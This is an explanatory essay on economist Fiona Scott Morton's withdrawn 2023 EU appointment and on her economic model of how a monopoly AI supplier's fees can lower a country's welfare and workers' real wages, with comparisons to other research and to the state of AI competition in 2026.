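The next day the leaders of four political groups, which together held a large majority in the European Parliament, asked Vestager to reverse the decision. Their letter appears in Renew Europe's *The European Commission must defend EU's interests and reverse the decision* (2023). They objected to appointing a non-European to a strategic post at a time of concern about foreign interference, and to a potential conflict of interest with American technology companies. They also wrongly claimed that she had publicly opposed the DMA. She had supported the law and organized an international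 conference on the subject that March.

On July 17, 39 economists, including the Nobel laureate Bengt Holmström and the former IMF chief economist Olivier Blanchard, published a statement supporting her. Alayrac credits the initiative to another laureate, Jean Tirole, and found that at least half of the signatories had also worked as consultants. The signatories were well placed to judge her ability, but those who had consulted had an interest in treating such work as normal.

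President Emmanuel Macron said on July 18 that he was doubtful about the choice. He said that if no European researcher was good enough, Europe's academic systems had a very big problem. He added that China and the United States would not put a European at the heart of their own decisions.

That evening Vestager answered questions from the Parliament's economic committee. She described the job as advisory, with no power to open a case or approve a merger. She said it would be wrong to deprive Europeans of the best advice, and she treated Scott Morton's experience with companies as an advantage. When members asked how an American could obtain security clearance, Vestager replied that the job did not require it. She did not publish a list of the conflicts the Commission had identified. Five other commissioners, including France's Thierry Breton, also wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula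 von der Leyen, asking her to reassess the appointment.

Vestager announced Scott Morton's withdrawal on July 19. Scott Morton's withdrawal letter is quoted in Euronews' *Scott Morton, an American economist, withdraws from running for a key EU* (2023). In it, she attributed the controversy to "the selection of a non-European to fill this position" and did not mention her clients. She also wrote that the competition department needed the EU's full backing. In August she told the Telegraph that French society was "too insecure to let an American work for the EU".

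She later told Alayrac that her consulting became an issue only afterwards, in the press, because she was American. Her nationality probably explains much of the reaction, since her predecessor, Pierre Régibeau, had worked with CRA for much longer without a comparable dispute. But the six organizations had objected to her clients more than two months before the French government spoke up.

### Would recusal have left her able to do the job?

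Published accounts differ on which cases Scott Morton would have been barred from working on at the Commission. Agence Europe's *Despite criticism, European Commission is maintaining appointment of American Fiona Scott Morton* quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that she could not work on her own past cases or, for two years, on cases involving companies she had worked for. The competition specialist Christophe Carugati described a narrower rule in Bruegel's *The unjustified campaign against the nomination of Fiona Scott Morton*, with the two-year ban covering only companies she had worked for in the 12 months before taking office.

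Under the narrow rule, she would have had to avoid Microsoft but could have worked on Amazon, since her consulting for it had ended by late 2021. Under the broad rule, she would have had to avoid Microsoft, Amazon and Apple until September 2025, two thirds of the way through her initial three-year term. Vestager told the committee that the excluded cases would number "a handful or less" and that a member of the chief economist's team would replace her on them, according to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager addresses MEPs' concerns about integrity and nationality*. Scott Morton says she had one current conflict, over Microsoft's purchase of Activision. Alayrac argues that publishing such a short list would have helped her.

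Georg Riekeles, by contrast, argued in the European Policy Centre's *After the Scott Morton storm, the fight is on for Big Tech* (2023) that Scott Morton would be of little use in critical parts of the job, including enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. Tommaso Valletti, who had previously held the post, warned that the Commission would lose "its thinking head" on the files she was excluded from. Carugati answered that her team could still work on those files and that digital markets were only one of the sectors the department oversees.

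Later events partly support both sides. Under the broad rule, she would have missed most of the Teams investigation and the DMA case that led to Apple's fine in April 2025. She could still have advised on the case against Meta, on Google, and on mergers and state aid outside the technology sector. Recusal would therefore have left her with a substantial job, but without some of the work for which her research best qualified her. Recusal from individual cases would also not have covered general guidance. The chief economist helps draft guidelines, and advice on interpreting the DMA would have affected her former clients along with every other gatekeeper.

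### Her later criticism of Amazon and Apple

Scott Morton had consulted for both Amazon and Apple. Her remarks to ProMarket about Amazon's MFNs in November 2023 went against Amazon's interests, and her support for the DMA's app-store rules in 2024 went against Apple's.

The criticism, though, is weak evidence about whether she was biased. She had made the case against platform MFNs in 2018, before Amazon hired her, so her remarks in 2023 show only that working for Amazon did not permanently change her mind. By then Amazon had stopped paying her, and she had just lost a post partly because people thought she was too close to such companies. She had less to lose by criticizing Amazon than she would have had in 2020, and doing so may have helped her reputation.

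In papers published in 2020, while Apple and Amazon were paying her, Scott Morton set out detailed cases against Google and Facebook but not against either client. An economist can be honest in every paper and still avoid writing about her clients, and readers who check only her arguments will not notice. But she may have chosen Google and Facebook for other reasons, since the British evidence the papers relied on was about those two companies.

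## What happens when AI is sold by a firm with market power

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) find that if a supplier with market power keeps AI expensive, a country can become poorer after AI arrives, even though its firms have become more productive. Popular forecasts are often based on the assumption that AI will make goods and services cheap. The two economists had already written about platforms that take over tools their rivals depend on. Here they treat AI as an input that businesses buy, like electricity or labor.

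### How the model works

In the main model, a country imports AI from one foreign supplier. The country has skilled and unskilled workers and two sectors, A and B, neither of which exports. Only Sector B can use AI, and each of its many firms sells a slightly different version of the product.

A firm in sector B either adopts AI fully or does without it. If it adopts AI, it still needs some skilled workers but no unskilled ones, so its unskilled workers must look for jobs in sector A. Each additional worker there adds less to output than the one before, so unskilled wages fall. No firm takes this into account when it adopts AI, because its own decision barely affects wages.

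The supplier can charge a usage fee or an access fee. A usage fee, charged for each unit of AI, raises the cost of everything an AI-using firm makes, and the firm passes the increase on to its customers. An access fee is a fixed price for using AI at all. A firm must sell more to cover it, so the market supports fewer firms and customers have fewer versions of a product to choose from. The money from both fees also goes abroad, which leaves households with less to spend.

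Discovering oil or gas can hurt a country because the new industry draws workers away from other businesses and raises the price of local services. Economists call this "Dutch disease". AI can do damage in the opposite way, by pushing workers out of the booming sector and lowering their wages elsewhere.

### Why displaced workers can lose twice

Athey and Scott Morton use the term "double harm" for workers whose real wages fall when AI arrives and fall again when the price of AI rises. A real wage is what a worker's pay can buy.

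The second loss is surprising because workers replaced by a machine normally gain when it becomes more expensive, as some employers go back to hiring people. In this model, no firm gives up AI when the fee rises slightly, so the increase restores no unskilled jobs in sector B. It does make the sector's products more expensive for everyone, including its former workers.

As sector B shrinks, some of its skilled workers move to sector A, which can help the displaced workers by making unskilled workers there more productive and raising their pay. The benefit depends on how easily skilled and unskilled workers can do each other's jobs. If they are interchangeable in sector A, the benefit disappears and both groups lose. In that case, if households spend 40% of their income on sector B, a fee increase that adds 1% to its unit costs cuts real wages by about 0.4%. If sector A needs the two groups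 in fixed proportions, unskilled workers may gain overall.

Double harm can also occur in a simpler trade model, where world markets set the prices of both products. In one example, firms choose among three methods: no AI and mostly unskilled workers, some AI and mostly skilled workers, or a lot of AI and a few workers, mostly unskilled. With all wages equal to 1, firms start using some AI when its price falls to about 0.33 and switch to heavy use at about 0.28. Just below 0.28, unskilled workers may already be worse off than without AI. A higher AI price then hurts them again, because it shrinks a sector whose workers are again mostly unskilled.

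The online appendix of the September 2025 version also claims double harm where sector B switches only once, from relying on unskilled workers to relying on skilled ones. Those results are unreliable because the appendix defines sector B as skill-intensive when AI is cheaper than at the switching point, then treats it as unskilled-intensive at those same prices. The main text concludes instead that, in the simplest version of this case, unskilled workers hurt by cheap AI gain when its price rises. The main model does not depend on the faulty results, and the version for the book *The Economics of Transformative AI* may correct them.

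### The gain or loss to the country

One equation combines the effects on costs, variety and income. It compares the country's welfare, meaning its real income, with AI (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0):

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F+φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1+α/(σ−1))

- W is welfare.
- m is unit cost, or what a firm in sector B spends to make one more unit, including any usage fee.
- α is the share of income that households spend on sector B.
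- F is a fixed license fee that each firm in sector B pays at home and that goes back to households.
- φ is the access fee, which goes to the foreign supplier.
- σ measures how readily customers switch between different firms' versions of the product. At σ = 5, each firm charges 25% more than its unit cost.
- Y is national income, which consists of wages and the license fees. The equation measures Y and m relative to prices in sector A.

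Lower unit costs raise welfare, and they matter more when households spend more on sector B. The access fee lowers welfare by reducing the number of firms. Income has an exponent above 1 because richer households also support more firms, and so more variety.

Suppose α is 0.4 and σ is 5. The table gives the welfare gain if income stayed the same, and the fall in income that would cancel it.

| Unit cost with AI | Access fee | Welfare gain at unchanged income | Fall in income that cancels the gain |
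|---|---|---|---|
| 50% lower | None | 32% | 22% |
| 50% lower | Half of F | 27% | 19% |
| 19% lower | None | 9% | 7% |
| 19% lower | Half of F | 4% | 4% |

If AI halves unit costs and the supplier charges no access fee, the country is better off unless its income falls by more than 22%. If fees leave unit costs only 19% lower and the access fee is half of F, a 4% fall in income wipes out the gain. Most of the difference comes from the higher unit cost. The access fee would matter more if customers saw the firms' products as less alike.

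The equation does not predict how far income would fall, which depends on wages and on the fees that leave the country. A country can also gain overall while some of its people lose. The same calculation, done separately for each group, can show unskilled workers losing even when AI is cheap.

### How high the fees can go

The supplier cannot charge whatever it likes, because a firm can still make its product without AI. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations of fees at which firms will adopt the "adoption frontier". The highest usage fee is:

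highest usage fee = c × (F/(F+φ))^(1/(σ−1)) − s

Here c is the unit cost of a firm that uses no AI while its competitors do, and s is what an AI-using firm still spends on skilled labor per unit.

Suppose c is $100, s is $40 and σ is again 5. With no access fee, the supplier can charge up to $60 a unit. With an access fee of half of F, it can charge only about $50, because firms need a larger saving on each unit to cover the fee.

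The displaced workers' wages help set this limit. Once most firms have adopted AI, unskilled workers are cheaper to hire, so a firm has less reason to pay for AI. At the $60 fee, a firm using AI has the same $100 unit cost as a firm that hires people at the new, lower wages. Prices in sector B then fall only as much as the cost of producing without AI has fallen, and the supplier keeps the rest of the saving.

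Capping one fee may therefore achieve little. If a regulator limited the usage fee to $40 in this example, firms would still adopt AI with an access fee of up to 1.44 times F, and a fee that high would cut the number of firms by 59% at the same level of income. If the regulator banned access fees instead, the supplier could return to charging $60 a unit. These figures hold wages constant, which a full calculation would not.

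In standard pricing theory, a monopolist with a fixed number of customers keeps its usage fee low so that they buy more, and takes its profit through a fixed fee. Here the fixed fee also reduces the number of customers, so the supplier has reason to use both fees. It usually charges as much as the frontier allows when skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in sector A. When they cannot, high fees reduce the country's income more sharply, and the supplier may earn more by charging less because households then spend more on sector B.

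### What the model leaves out

The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how large these effects would be in a real economy. It also treats AI as a single industry, although a business may pay separately for computing power, a model and an application.

The main model leaves out how the country pays for its AI. Both sectors sell only at home, so the country earns no foreign money. Athey and Scott Morton leave exports for later work, and suggest that including them could make the outcome worse for some countries. If AI does the work of call centers everywhere, for example, a country that sells call-center services loses income from abroad.

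The assumption that profits leave the country fits a small importer better than the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. Their profits can reach Americans through dividends, salaries and taxes. The authors argue that the model is still a useful approximation where few people share in those profits, but a country that can tax the profits effectively would lose much less.

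Another weak point is the assumption that unskilled workers bear the displacement. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review from the International Center for Law & Economics, covers studies in which AI cut the time people needed for tasks by 15% to more than 50% and benefited less experienced workers most. The review finds limited support for assuming either widespread displacement or lasting monopoly. However, studies of workers who use AI as an assistant provide little evidence about what happens when AI takes over the whole job, and the review's labor-market data end in 2025.

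### Do high AI prices protect workers?

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach a different conclusion about workers. In their model, AI and people supply the same skill, and every extra unit of AI lowers the wage for that skill. A monopolist sells less AI to keep the price up, which "already protects workers from the substituting effects of AI at the expense of consumers". Pascual Restrepo, a Yale colleague of Scott Morton's, discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

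They tested the idea with US data on 525 occupations, imagining an AI that could do the work of each one at half the cost. A company interested only in profit would at first charge about 32% more than its costs. This markup would rise to 50% as workers moved to other jobs and stopped competing with the AI. A company that also valued economic efficiency would mark up by about 15% at first and 20% in the long run.

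Concern for poorer households hardly changed the best price for AI that replaces low-paid work. Many low-paid workers live with someone who earns more, and the average cashier's household is near the middle of the income distribution. Many of the poorest households have no earnings to lose to AI. Lehr and Restrepo therefore recommend prices closer to cost, with a possible exception in the very short run, when workers have had little time to adjust.

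Both pairs of economists favor cheaper AI, but they disagree about whether it would come at the expense of displaced workers. That depends on how employers respond to a higher price. Lehr and Restrepo's gradual response is probably more realistic in the early years, because some businesses gain little from AI and would drop it if the price rose. The all-or-nothing choice in Athey and Scott Morton's model becomes more plausible once firms have closed whole departments. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country may lose skills and organizations that are costly to rebuild, which would also weaken its bargaining position on the price of AI.

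### How much market power AI suppliers have

Athey and Scott Morton argue that an AI monopoly could emerge if governments do not act, because advanced AI has high fixed costs and established companies control valuable data and ways of reaching customers. They do not claim that one already exists. According to Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a study by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra also found that the market for the most advanced models may become extremely concentrated, and that AI firms will have growing incentives to combine with chip makers and sellers of consumer products.

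In late 2026 the market for AI models is competitive, at least compared with the single supplier in the economic model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell leading systems. Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these are some months behind the leading systems. Storm (2026) reported in *Russell's Teapot* growing competition and a developing price war in April, and described important AI companies as unable to recover their rising costs.

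This competition changes the adoption frontier. A business that can use a cheaper model will compare a supplier's fees with the cost of that model as well as the cost of hiring people. The supplier can then charge more than the cheaper model costs only if its own is better or more convenient. If open-weight models stay close behind, the supplier's fees should be well below those of the monopolist in the paper.

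Price wars can also leave fewer competitors, as some did in Scott Morton's shipping study. If AI companies are selling below cost, today's low prices are weak evidence of what prices will be after some of those companies fail or merge.

Even if AI models compete with one another, firms may also have market power in other parts of the industry. The MIT economist Catherine Tucker discussed the paper at its conference and published a *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). In Analysis Group's *Competition and the AI Stack* (2026), she divides AI into four layers: hardware, cloud services, models and applications. She expects many competition experts to concentrate on applications, and emphasizes network effects, data and the cost of switching. Tucker has consulted for many technology companies, as she disclosed in *How does competition policy need to change in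 a world of AI* (2024).

Even a free model needs chips to run on, and Athey and Scott Morton mention Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips. They also point to phone operating systems and office software, whose owners can favor their own AI. One such bottleneck could keep prices high for users even if a dozen companies made good models.

The number of AI laboratories is a poor measure of market power. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard that also covers whether new firms can enter and grow, how easily customers can switch, and who has access to essential inputs. The weight given to each measure would vary by technology and over time. This is more informative than a count, although regulators and companies could easily disagree about the weights.

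### Regulation, innovation and the proposed antitrust exemption

Athey and Scott Morton recommend that governments either promote competition or regulate both fees, and also help displaced workers move into useful jobs. A government could, for instance, pay for more teaching, nursing and care, and train people for that work. Open models could help keep prices down. A small country could also use its control over local data or its financial system to bargain with foreign suppliers.

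They acknowledge that strict limits on profit could reduce investment in better AI. Their model cannot show how strict is too strict, because it assumes the AI already exists and leaves out the cost of inventing it. A fee far above the cost of running a model may not cover the cost of developing it, and the losses that Storm describes make this a serious objection to price caps in 2026. High fees can also hold back innovation by keeping out smaller firms that would have found new uses for AI. Where competition is possible, it is a safer remedy than a price cap because a regulator does not have to guess how much profit developers need.

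Scott Morton and Athey took these concerns to a wider audience in an essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford collection on AI and society. Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025) describes the essay as a warning that AI may concentrate political as well as economic power. Scott Morton and Athey argue that benefits to consumers are far from inevitable and propose policies for sharing the gains widely.

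AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down AI development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Scott Morton responded to the request in a ProMarket article. Her other writing on AI concerns competition and workers.

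The 2025 model helps explain why the terms of an exemption would matter. Companies that agree on when to release new systems could also find it easier to keep prices high, and if they set fees together, their customers would in effect face a single supplier. An exemption that covered only specific safety measures and excluded prices would carry less of this risk. But delaying a better or cheaper system also weakens competition, even if the companies never discuss its price.
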